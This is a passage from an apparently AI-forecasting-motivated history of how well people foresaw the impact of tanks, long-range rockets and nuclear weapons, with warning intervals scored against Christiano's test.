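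At Cambrai the British army massed its tanks on firm ground and did without the usual long bombardment. The gunners had learned to aim by calculation, so they didn't need ranging shots that would give the attack away. Tanks flattened the wire and dropped bundles of brushwood into the widest trenches to cross them. The British took more ground in a few hours than they had in months at Ypres that year, but they had few fresh troops to send through the gap. Ten days later a German counter-attack recovered much of the ground.

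Amiens was a much larger victory, and the German commander Erich Ludendorff called it the black day of the German army. But within days few tanks were still usable, and the advance slowed. The tanks moved at about walking pace, and heat and engine fumes exhausted their crews. Hill thinks tanks were never likely to restore movement on their own, because defenders could bring up reserves faster than attackers could cross a battlefield. He considers artillery the dominant arm of 1918 and tanks a useful support against strongpoints the artillery had missed. Keller and Miller rate tanks higher, arguing that they could nearly always break a trench line, though with heavy losses, and that the prospect of huge American tank fleets in 1919 probably encouraged Germany to ask for an armistice.

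### What the German army knew

The German army seems to have had no useful warning of tanks before the Somme, even though Burstyn's idea had been available to it. It built no general-purpose armoured cars until late 1915, which Hill, following another historian, attributes to a failure to see what they were for. Churchill feared in January 1915 that Germany was preparing a similar surprise, but it wasn't.

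The Germans had known about tanks for fourteen months by the Battle of Cambrai. Two days before the attack, prisoners told them that tanks were gathering in the area. Local commanders put some troops on alert, but nobody expected hundreds of tanks.

Germany's own tank, the A7V, first fought in March 1918, and German factories completed only 20. So even after seeing a tank in battle, Germany needed about eighteen months to field one, as long as Britain had taken to field its first tanks after first ordering one.

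### Plan 1919 and the campaign of 1940

Fuller thought tanks had so far attacked the wrong target. In May 1918 he drafted what became known as Plan 1919. Fast tanks, supported by aircraft, would drive past the front line and attack the headquarters behind it, so that the troops at the front would stop receiving orders. Heavy tanks, infantry and artillery would then break the line, and a third force would pursue the enemy. The plan needed nearly 5,000 tanks. The fast ones were to be a new model that existed only on paper, with a top speed of about 20 miles an hour. The war ended before the plan could be used, and the model never went into service.

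In 1920 Fuller predicted that tanks would revolutionise warfare, and that future armies would rely on powerful machines and need few men. He was right about the revolution, but the armies of the Second World War were enormous and most of their soldiers still travelled on foot.

Others developed similar ideas. In Britain the writer Basil Liddell Hart publicised them, and in 1927 the army tested a mechanised force on Salisbury Plain. Soviet officers, notably Vladimir Triandafillov and Mikhail Tukhachevsky, worked out "deep battle", in which aircraft, guns and tanks strike the whole depth of a defence at once. Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot in 1937, and the Red Army broke up its large tank corps in 1939. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to own tanks, so it secretly tested prototypes in the Soviet Union. In his 1937 book *Achtung – Panzer!*, Heinz Guderian argued that tanks should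 fight in divisions with their own motorised infantry, guns and engineers, all commanded by radio.

Informed people disagreed about the evidence. In March 1937 massed Italian tanks attacked at Guadalajara in the Spanish Civil War, got stuck in bad weather and were defeated. According to Keller and Miller, French and Soviet observers concluded that tanks should not be massed, while the Germans blamed the way the Italians had used them. In 1939 Philippe Pétain, France's most famous living soldier, argued that mines and anti-tank guns could halt a tank offensive. The Red Army did this at Kursk in 1943, but Pétain was wrong to think that the French army was ready to do it in 1940.

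On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked in the west with about 2,400 tanks, well over half of them light. France had more than 3,000 on that front, many with thicker armour and better guns. But the French had scattered a large share of their tanks among the infantry, and few French tanks had good radios. Germany put its tanks into ten armoured divisions and sent most of them through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where the French did not expect a major attack. The Germans crossed the Meuse on 13 May with heavy air support and reached the Channel a week later. France asked for an armistice within six weeks of the initial attack.

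The surprise was in how the weapons were used. All of them were familiar, the theory was in print, and Germany had demonstrated it in Poland eight months earlier. The choice of route, which had nothing to do with tanks, also added to the shock. Even the German high command had not expected such success, and it halted its armoured divisions more than once because it feared for their flanks.

### Scoring the case

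The result depends on which battle counts as the tank's major impact. If it is the 1940 campaign, the warning interval is 25 years, and the tank easily passes Christiano's test, because an informed officer in 1937 could have read Guderian.

If the tank's major impact came at Amiens, the interval is just over three years. In August 1915 a British general who had read Swinton's specification would have found an important role for tanks plausible. Many War Office engineers would not, and German officers had no reason to consider the question. If the impact came at Cambrai, the case is harder still, because in November 1914 the tank was only a suggestion that Swinton and a few others were circulating. On these dates the tank comes much closer than the aeroplane to being a counterexample, although its effect in 1917 and 1918 was modest enough that one could reasonably say it was not major.

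No prediction of the tank qualifies as "dated". Wells gave no date, and Fuller's plan, which came closest to the method used in 1940, was written for a war 21 years earlier. The narrower claim that first versions are too poor to matter much holds up well. Little Willie, the first prototype, never fought, and most of the tanks that fought a year later failed to reach the enemy.

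## Rockets and long-range missiles

A rocket moves by throwing burned gas out of its tail. It carries its own oxygen as well as its fuel, so it needs no air. Armies had fired small powder rockets for centuries, but by 1900 better guns had largely replaced them. The central theory behind much bigger rockets was published 39 years before anyone successfully flew one.

### The rocket equation

In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the small Russian town of Kaluga, began by ruling out alternatives to the rocket. Balloons could not leave the atmosphere. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower could throw a projectile 300 km up, but everything inside would weigh about 1,000 times as much as usual while in the barrel. A rocket could reach the same speed more gradually.

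To find how much speed, imagine a rocket far from any planet, with no gravity or air. When it throws a little gas backwards, it gains as much forward momentum as the gas carries away. A 10-tonne rocket that expels 100 kg of gas at 2,000 metres a second gains about 20 metres a second. Once it has burned half its mass and weighs 5 tonnes, the same 100 kg adds about 40. Adding up all these small gains gives

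change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes high speeds expensive. A rocket that weighs three times as much full as empty gains 1.1 times its exhaust speed, and to gain twice that it must weigh nine times as much full as empty.

Tsiolkovsky proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and put the exhaust speed at 5,700 metres a second. At that speed, fuel weighing three times as much as the rest of the rocket would take it almost to orbit. He was too optimistic, because he assumed nearly all the heat would turn into motion and ignored gravity and air resistance in this calculation. Modern hydrogen engines manage about 4,500 metres a second, and the fuel has to weigh about seven times as much as everything else. But he had the right equation, and he wrote that a solution would take a thousand times more work than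 he had done.

The German V-2 of the Second World War illustrates the equation. It weighed about 12.5 tonnes full and 4 tonnes empty, and its exhaust left at about 2 km a second. Multiplying that exhaust speed by the natural logarithm of 12.5/4, which is 1.14, gives a possible speed gain of about 2.3 km a second. The V-2 reached only about 1.6 km a second, mainly because gravity slowed it during the minute or so that its engine ran.

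Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km a second, including losses to gravity and air drag. With the V-2's exhaust speed, a single rocket would have to weigh 110 times as much full as empty, leaving less than 1% of its launch weight for tanks, engine and payload, which is too little for any engineer to work with. The solution is to stack rockets and drop each one when its fuel is gone, so that the next does not have to accelerate empty tanks. Each stage adds speed, and four with the V-2's proportions would provide almost enough to reach orbit. Robert Goddard, an American physicist, patented a rocket with stages in 1914, and Tsiolkovsky described "rocket trains" in 1929.

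Few people outside Russia read the 1903 paper until after Tsiolkovsky's death in 1935, but this mattered little. According to History of Information's *Tsiolkovsky Begins Modern Spaceflight Theory*, Robert Esnault-Pelterie, a French aircraft builder, published on the subject in 1913, and Goddard followed in 1919. Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking teacher from Transylvania, had independently worked out much of the same theory by 1923. Anyone who knew Newton's laws and some calculus could derive it, so several people had separately brought the long-range rocket to "argued" on the foresight scale.

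### From amateurs to the German army

Tsiolkovsky's paper drew little reaction, while Goddard's caused an uproar, according to EBSCO. *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919) was mostly about sending instruments higher than balloons could reach, but Goddard also discussed hitting the Moon with enough flash powder for astronomers to see the explosion. A rocket works in a vacuum because it pushes against its own gas, and Goddard reported in the paper that he had fired small rockets in a vacuum chamber. In January 1920 *The New York Times* nevertheless objected that a rocket in a vacuum would have nothing to push against, and wrote that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

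This was a worse error than the same newspaper's joke about flying machines, because a reader could have refuted it from a textbook. It also made Goddard more secretive. In March 1926 he launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket from a farm in Massachusetts, and it rose 41 feet.

Oberth had more influence. In *Die Rakete zu den Planetenräumen* (1923) he argued that existing technology could send machines above the atmosphere, that improved machines could stay in space and carry people, and that building them might become profitable within a few decades. His book helped inspire a German society for space travel in 1927, and similar clubs followed in the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Their members published a great deal and built small rockets, which often exploded. One of their books, a 1929 study by an Austrian engineer, translated as Noordung (1995), *The Problem of Space Travel*,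 described a crewed station in an orbit that would match the Earth's rotation.

German artillery officers funded the early work on long-range rockets. The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's heavy artillery but did not mention rockets. Karl Becker, head of ballistics at the army's weapons office, began a rocket programme in about 1930 and assigned Walter Dornberger, an artillery captain, to it. In 1932 they hired Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old member of the Berlin club. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) attributes the army's interest to a desire to replace the Paris gun, which had shelled Paris from up to 130 km away in 1918. In 1936 Dornberger asked for a rocket that could carry a tonne of explosive about twice as far as the Paris gun's range. The long-range rocket was therefore "planned" from about 1930, some fourteen years before anyone fired one in war.

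### The V-2

After two failures earlier that year, the V-2 flew successfully on 3 October 1942, rising to about 85 km and landing some 190 km away. AI Impacts estimates that this altitude represented 120 years of progress at the previous rate. A steeper test flight in 1944 reached 175 km, a further jump of only 11 years. The Paris gun had made a larger jump of 227 years in 1918, when its shells rose to 42 km. These estimates depend on an incomplete list of records, but the V-2 roughly doubled an altitude record that had stood for 24 years.

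British officials learned of the rocket before it arrived but disagreed about whether it was real. In 1943 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, suspected a hoax. He and several other experts wrongly assumed that the rocket burned solid fuel, as British rockets did, which would have required an enormously heavy casing to cover the distance. Other scientists took the reports seriously, and in August 1943 the Royal Air Force bombed the rocket station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast.

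The public had no warning of the V-2. On 7 September 1944 the minister Duncan Sandys told reporters that the battle of London was over, except perhaps for a few last shots. The first V-2s hit the city the next day. They flew faster than sound, so people on the ground heard nothing before the explosion. The government waited two months to admit what was happening.

Germany launched about 3,000 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp. They killed some 2,700 people in Britain and probably around 5,000 in all, or fewer than two for each rocket. In *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), the historian Michael Neufeld estimates that the programme cost about half a billion dollars at the time, and that all the V-2s together delivered little more explosive than one large British air raid. At least 10,000 prisoners died in the camps and tunnels where they were forced to build the rockets, more than were killed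 in the V-2 attacks.

The V-2 was almost exactly the machine Dornberger had planned, but he misjudged its military value. Historians generally regard it as a poor use of resources. A bomber could return with another load, whereas each V-2 could deliver only one tonne and often missed its target by miles. Germany could have used the labour and materials to produce fighters and fuel.

### Clarke and RAND

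The V-2 changed what informed people could believe about rockets by showing that large liquid-fuelled engines worked. In July 1945, Arthur C. Clarke, a young British radar officer, submitted a paper on relay satellites to the Royal Air Force's censor, according to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke*. *Wireless World*, a magazine for radio engineers, published it that October as "Extra-Terrestrial Relays".

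Clarke wanted to broadcast television across oceans. Television signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a mast reaches only about a hundred miles. A satellite orbiting above the equator, 42,000 km from the Earth's centre, takes 24 hours to go round, so it stays over one spot. Three of them could cover almost the whole world. Clarke estimated that a rocket would need a total of 10 km a second to reach low orbit, and called its development "only a matter of years". A rocket first reached orbit twelve years later, and the first television relay satellite over a fixed point followed in 1964.

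Clarke was less accurate about the details. He expected crews to live on the relay stations, and he thought mirrors might power the stations by heating a steam engine, though he also mentioned turning sunlight directly into electricity. He expected atomic rockets within twenty years. But his article also reported that German engineers thought a space station possible in fifty to a hundred years, and Clarke was much closer than they were.

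According to *U.S. satellite proposals, 1945-49*, von Braun told American interrogators in 1945 that multistage rockets could orbit the Earth, and a US Navy committee recommended a satellite programme that October. The Army Air Forces did not want to leave satellites to the navy, so their research chief, Curtis LeMay, gave Project RAND, a new research group at the Douglas Aircraft Company, three weeks to study the idea. RAND produced *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946).

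RAND's engineers designed a four-stage rocket that would burn alcohol and liquid oxygen, as the V-2 did, and put 500 pounds into orbit. Three decades later, Hans Mark, a senior air force official, was still recommending their study in a memorandum to the White House budget office (Mark 1977, *RAND Studies*). The weights listed in the attached copy of the study show how staging works.

| Stage | Weight at ignition (lb) | Weight with its fuel gone (lb) | Weight it carries (lb) |
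| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 233,669 | 93,669 | 53,689 |
| 2 | 53,689 | 21,489 | 11,829 |
| 3 | 11,829 | 4,729 | 2,868 |
| 4 | 2,868 | 1,148 | 500 |

Each stage weighs 2.5 times as much at the start of its burn as at the end. At an exhaust speed of 2.5 km a second, each stage adds 2.3 km a second, and four add about 9.2. RAND estimated that structure would make up about 16% of such a rocket's weight, so even with no payload, a single stage would reach only about half the required speed. A bigger rocket would not have helped, because tanks become relatively heavier above a certain size.

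The engineers thought the project would take about five years and cost around $150 million. They listed uses in weather forecasting, communications, astronomy and directing missiles, and compared themselves to people trying to foresee the Second World War's bombers before the Wrights had flown. They noted that an intercontinental missile would need a very similar rocket. In a follow-up paper nine months later, RAND's Jimmy Lipp asked readers to imagine another country launching first and "the consternation and admiration that would be felt here".

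This was an excellent forecast, but it depended on someone funding the project, and the US government did not approve a satellite until 1955. An estimate of how long a project will take cannot give a completion date until someone decides to start.

### Bush and the intercontinental missile

Few people were better informed about military technology than Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that nobody knew how to land a rocket accurately on a target 3,000 miles away, and that it would not happen for a very long time. "I think we can leave that out of our thinking," he said. In 1949 he still thought such missiles would be far too expensive for what they could do. Other advisers were more hopeful. Theodore von Kármán's 1945 report to the Army Air Forces included a drawing of a rocket with a range of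 6,000 miles.

In 1946 the Army Air Forces gave the aircraft maker Convair a contract for a test rocket, but the programme ended in 1949 after three launches. Many historians have blamed the delay that followed on air force officers who preferred bombers. Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, argues that the technical difficulties and the limited power of early atomic bombs mattered more. On this view Bush's scepticism was reasonable when he expressed it, because a missile that missed by several miles was little use with the bombs of 1945, but he wrongly assumed that warheads would not improve.

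Hydrogen bombs made long-range missiles more practical, because they were far more powerful than earlier bombs and would soon be light enough to fit on a missile. In February 1954 the Teapot Committee, a group of scientists chaired by the mathematician John von Neumann, advised the air force that it could relax its accuracy requirement from about a quarter of a mile to two or three miles. The committee thought a reorganised programme could have missiles ready in roughly six to eight years. The air force made the work a high priority in March, and its first intercontinental missile, Atlas, entered service in 1959. The forecast was slightly too cautious but close enough to count as "dated".

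The Soviet Union approved its own missile, the R-7, a few months after the Teapot report. It flew the full distance across Siberia in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* compares weapons by how fast they could cross the Atlantic. Bombers of the 1950s could cross at roughly 500 knots, while the R-7 would probably have averaged about 10,000, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts is unsure of the missile's speed but thinks the jump was at least 100 years.

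The size of this jump comes partly from physics. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. One flying at only twice a bomber's speed would fall into the sea long before crossing it, so the record could not include a slow missile. Range itself grew in steps that missile engineers could follow. The V-2 reached about 320 km, a Soviet successor of 1953 reached 1,200 km, and the R-7 reached several thousand. AI Impacts also finds no surprising progress in altitude among the rockets between 1946 and the R-7.

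### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 an R-7 rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The launch alarmed many Americans, although both countries' satellite plans had been public for more than two years. In July 1955 the White House had announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme running from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Soviet scientists announced similar plans within days. In the summer of 1957 a Soviet magazine for amateur radio operators published the frequencies on which to listen for the satellite.

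Sputnik's launch in October 1957 shocked people because the Soviet Union had put up a satellite first. Most Americans assumed that their country led the world in technology, and had paid little attention to Soviet claims. Sputnik weighed 84 kg, many times as much as the small satellites the United States was preparing, and a rocket that could lift it could probably carry a nuclear weapon to an American city. The Soviet Union had announced a successful test of the rocket as a missile in August. Sceptics could dismiss that announcement, but anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite. In December, the rocket carrying the first American satellite rose about four feet and exploded on live television.

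Officials had less excuse for surprise, because the National Security Council, which advises the president, had warned in May 1955 that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. Eisenhower nevertheless kept the American satellite separate from the missile programme and did not treat the launch as a race. He understood the satellite's technical value but badly misjudged the reaction, which Lipp had predicted ten years earlier.

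The R-7 was a poor weapon. Soviet engineers had designed it to carry a very heavy warhead, and according to Wikipedia's *R-7 Semyorka* the missile weighed 280 tonnes. New Space Economy reports that crews needed up to 20 hours to prepare it for launch, and that American spy planes could easily find its huge launch sites. The power needed to lift the warhead also made the R-7 an excellent space launcher, and its descendants still fly.

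### Scoring the case

The V-2 had no major impact on the war. The missile's major impact is dated in the table to about 1960, when both superpowers had begun to deploy weapons that could reach each other's cities in half an hour. The left column covers all long-range rockets as one technology, while the right column covers only missiles that can cross an ocean.

| | Long-range rocket | Intercontinental missile |
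| --- | --- | --- |
| First serious plan | 1930 | 1946 |
| First working version | 1942 | 1957 |
| Major impact | About 1960 | About 1960 |
| Warning interval | 30 years | 14 years |
| Rollout interval | 18 years | 3 years |

Either way, the case passes Christiano's test easily. By 1957 the R-7 was flying and Atlas had begun its tests, so an informed outsider would have found the impact plausible. Dating the impact to 1957 would give much the same result, because by 1954 specialists had been familiar with the idea of an intercontinental rocket for years. Bush and Cherwell show that even eminent advisers could misjudge a rocket's prospects a few years ahead, but both were arguing with colleagues who were right.

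The intercontinental missile's rollout interval was three years, much shorter than the aeroplane's eleven. The United States was developing the missiles, their warheads and their bases at the same time, so it did not have to wait for a successful flight before preparing to deploy them. The first version was still too clumsy to matter much, which fits the narrower claim about first versions.

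## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

A nuclear weapon releases energy from the nuclei of atoms, which hold millions of times as much energy as the chemical bonds in ordinary explosives. Scientists knew by 1903 that this energy existed, but they did not know how to release it in large amounts until early 1939. Six and a half years later, in August 1945, two atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

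### Forty years of speculation

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the public discussion of atomic energy back to the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. Frederick Soddy, a British chemist, wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps lacked only a detonator. During the First World War he estimated that a pound of matter could release as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite. Splitting every atom in a pound of uranium releases about as much as 8,000 tons of dynamite. But radioactive atoms break down at their own pace, and the breakdown of one does not set off the next.

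H. G. Wells drew on Soddy's work for his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). Scientists in the novel learn to release atomic energy in 1933, and in a world war in 1956 airmen destroy the great cities with atomic bombs that each keep exploding for weeks. Wells took the idea of atomic energy from real physics but made up the means of releasing it, so the bomb was still only "imagined" on the foresight scale. He had no basis for his dates, though they turned out to be close.

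In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was "talking moonshine". Quotations often leave out the phrase about present means. Rutherford's laboratory had split lithium nuclei in 1932 by firing protons at them, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. Each split released 17 million electron volts (a unit for the energy of single particles), while accelerating all the protons that missed took more than a million times as much energy.

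Rutherford was right that bombarding atoms with protons was a poor way to produce energy, but in private he was less certain that atomic energy had no practical use. In about 1930 he had suggested to Maurice Hankey, the official who had backed the tank during the First World War, that nuclear experiments might one day matter for defence. In 1936 he said that neutrons, which his colleague James Chadwick had discovered four years earlier, opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them using little energy. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was more pessimistic, saying the same year that practical atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned.

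### Szilard's missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech. According to his *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he was crossing a London street when he saw a way around the problem. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, releasing four neutrons that could split four more. After about 80 doublings, which take about a millionth of a second in a bomb, a kilogram of the material would have split.

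Szilard began applying for patents in March 1934. He assigned the one on chain reactions to the Admiralty, because only the government could keep a patent secret. It contained no design for a bomb and named no element that would work. He first suspected beryllium because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He tried to raise £2,000 to test every element, but failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same week, chemists in Berlin were puzzling over their results with uranium, the element he needed.

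The patent is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds. Szilard had half of a mechanism, and a physicist could reasonably have ignored him in 1934. But the idea let Szilard understand the significance of the Berlin experiments within hours of hearing about them.

### The discovery of fission

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had stretched like a drop of liquid and broken in two. This process, fission, released about 200 million electron volts per nucleus, compared with a few per atom in the most energetic chemical reactions.

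When Otto Frisch told Niels Bohr about fission, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Physicists had argued about atomic energy for decades, but Badash and colleagues found no earlier speculation about splitting heavy nuclei, although the German chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that uranium might break into large pieces. Hardly anyone took her seriously. In California, Robert Oppenheimer heard the news and presented a mistaken proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on a colleague's instruments, and he was soon talking about bombs.

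A bomb required fission to release spare neutrons. Frisch at first assumed it couldn't release enough, because otherwise the world's uranium deposits would already have exploded. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and put it inside a block of beryllium, which gave off slow neutrons. At Columbia University on 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn aimed these neutrons at uranium. Since the source neutrons were slow, any fast ones had to come from fission, and the two men detected some that afternoon. Teams in New York and Paris soon estimated that each fission released between 2 and 3.5 neutrons. The correct figure is about 2.5.

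### Fermi's ten per cent

The best-known forecast from these weeks comes from Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had recently moved to Columbia. Szilard asked their colleague Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that fission might lead to bombs and that they should keep it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said the possibility was remote and put it at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

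The story comes from interviews Szilard gave around 1960, more than twenty years after the conversation, so the exact words are uncertain. Fermi was estimating the chance that fission released neutrons and could sustain a chain reaction, which nobody had yet measured, not the chance of a working bomb. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a retelling written for the debate about AI, adds that Fermi then reconsidered. In Szilard's own version, Fermi had already thought of the chain reaction himself and soon helped measure the neutrons, but he kept playing down the prospects of a chain reaction into 1940.

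Szilard also persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Einstein warned that a single bomb carried by ship might destroy a whole port, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. Roosevelt received the letter in October and appointed a committee. At its first meeting, an army colonel said that a new weapon usually took two wars to prove itself, and that morale won wars anyway. Eugene Wigner, one of the physicists, replied that if morale won wars, perhaps Congress could cut the army's budget. The committee promised $6,000, which arrived the following spring. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium from June 1939 until the money arrived.

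### A pound of uranium

Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, made the decisive argument. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons split uranium-235, while uranium-238 absorbs many neutrons without splitting, so a bomb of natural uranium looked hopeless. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls considered pure uranium-235, in which fast neutrons could sustain the reaction and most of the energy would be released before the metal blew itself apart.

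A fission bomb has a minimum size, called the critical mass. Fission produces neutrons throughout the metal, but some escape through the surface. A small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, so it loses neutrons faster than it makes them. In a large enough lump, fission produces neutrons faster than they escape. Two pieces that are each too small are safe while they are apart, and the Hiroshima bomb later worked by bringing two such pieces together.

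Frisch and Peierls calculated that the critical mass of uranium-235 was about 600 grams. In *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Reed (2025) gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms and attributes the error to an overestimate of how readily uranium-235 splits. The critical radius is proportional to the distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission, and the mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so underestimating that distance by a factor of just over four makes the calculated mass 77 times too small.

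The mistake made the project look much easier than it was. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) warned that the critical size was their only real uncertainty and proposed experiments to settle it. They were right about much else. They expected one bomb to destroy the centre of a big city, described the danger of fallout, and argued that the best defence against a German bomb was the threat to reply with another. They also thought that Britain might not want to use a weapon that was bound to kill so many civilians. They greatly underestimated the explosion, which they put at 1,000 tons of dynamite.

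### From the MAUD report to Trinity

The British government asked the physicist George Thomson, whom Szilard had failed to interest in chain reactions in the 1930s, to set up a committee, which became known as MAUD. The committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It expected a plant to cost about £5 million, and the material for a first bomb to be ready by the end of 1943. The date was wrong by less than two years, but the United States eventually spent around $500 million on just one of its uranium plants, about 25 times the committee's estimate at the exchange rate of the time.

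The report impressed Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, and in October 1941 Roosevelt approved a much larger effort. The army took over in 1942 and named it the Manhattan Project. On 2 December Fermi's team in Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite. Graphite slows neutrons without absorbing many, so enough reach uranium-235 to keep the reaction going. The pile produced half a watt. Reactors like it could turn uranium-238 into plutonium, another material for bombs. In an interview published by the American Institute of Physics, Szilard recalled telling Fermi that the day would go down as a black one in human history.

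At its peak in 1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. It cost roughly $2 billion in the dollars of the time, nearly all of it for factories and the materials they produced. In December 1944 its head, General Leslie Groves, predicted that a uranium bomb would be ready by about 1 August 1945 and would explode with the force of 10,000 tons of TNT.

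The plutonium bomb was more complicated than the uranium bomb and needed a test. Before the test, code-named Trinity, the scientists bet on its power, with guesses from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 with the force of about 21,000 tons. On 6 August, an American aircraft dropped the untested uranium bomb on Hiroshima. A plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August.

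### Who knew

| | 1939 | Late 1941 | July 1945 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allied project scientists | A bomb might be possible, but perhaps too heavy to fly | An aircraft could carry one, perhaps within about two years | It worked |
| Heads of government | Roosevelt had Einstein's letter | Roosevelt and Churchill had backed the work | Truman knew, and Stalin had reports from spies |
| German physicists | A bomb might be possible | It was possible in principle, but very difficult | They did not know the Allies had succeeded |
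| Newspaper readers | Atomic energy was front-page news | They heard almost nothing new | They knew nothing of the project |

The public had some early warning. In January 1939 Washington's *Evening Star* reported fission on its front page, though its reporter wrote that the discovery had no practical significance as a source of power for the moment. Badash and colleagues describe the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge that year. But the public had no sign that a government was building one. In 1944 a science-fiction magazine printed a story about a uranium-235 bomb, and American security officers investigated the author, who had worked from published articles.

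Scientists began the secrecy themselves. In the spring of 1940 Fermi measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs, and Szilard asked him not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of his department agreed with Szilard. This may have mattered a great deal, because German physicists made a similar measurement with impure graphite, concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water instead. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

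Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb project while he was vice-president, and received a full briefing only in late April 1945, after Roosevelt's death. Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, told him, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off. In August, British microphones recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard about Hiroshima. One of them, Werner Heisenberg, at first refused to believe it. He had started in 1939 with much the same published physics as the Allies, so his disbelief shows how hard it was to predict from that physics when a bomb would be built.

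### Energy per kilogram and per dollar

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the bomb's jump in energy per kilogram at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, close to the estimate of over 6,000 mentioned earlier. Other ways of extending the old trend give more than 3,000 years. The jump was so large because nuclear reactions release far more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, so gradual improvements to chemical explosives could not have produced it.

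Energy per dollar shows no such jump. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The same energy from an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 if development costs are shared among the nine bombs built by the summer of 1946. These figures are rough because the cost of a single plutonium bomb comes from a remark the pilot reportedly made to an admiral before bombing Nagasaki, and the TNT price dates from around the First World War and excludes the cost of a bomb casing.

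Energy is also a poor measure of destruction. A single large explosion wastes much of its energy on places it has already flattened, so the area of blast damage grows only with the two-thirds power of the energy. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey calculated that 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the damage at Hiroshima. This partly supports Christiano's doubt that the first atomic bombs were much more destructive than existing bombing. But the atomic bomb needed only one aircraft to carry it. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that aircraft and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried, so the cost of an attack may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of explosive energy.

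Grace also considers why progress is usually gradual. If people start a project as soon as it is worth the money, it will seldom be worth much more than it costs at first. The bomb's history doesn't fit this explanation, although its high cost seems to. Nobody rejected the idea in 1935 as slightly too expensive, because physicists generally didn't think it was possible.

### The hydrogen bomb and August 1945

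In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman accepts that nuclear weapons were an extreme discontinuity but argues that the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. He gives no figures, but the weapons did improve greatly. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join together. The first full test, in November 1952, used a device the size of a small building and released about 500 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb. By 1960 the United States had a missile warhead with nearly thirty times the Nagasaki bomb's energy and less than a tenth of its weight. The American stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

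Shulman is probably right about military power per dollar, but governments responded before it improved. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan that same week and Japan was already under blockade and heavy bombing. The effect on Soviet policy is clearer. On 20 August Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a bomb as fast as possible. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly devoted its first resolution to the control of atomic energy. The United States had only a handful of bombs at the time, and they added little to the destruction its air force could already cause, but they had changed what every major government planned for.

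### Power stations

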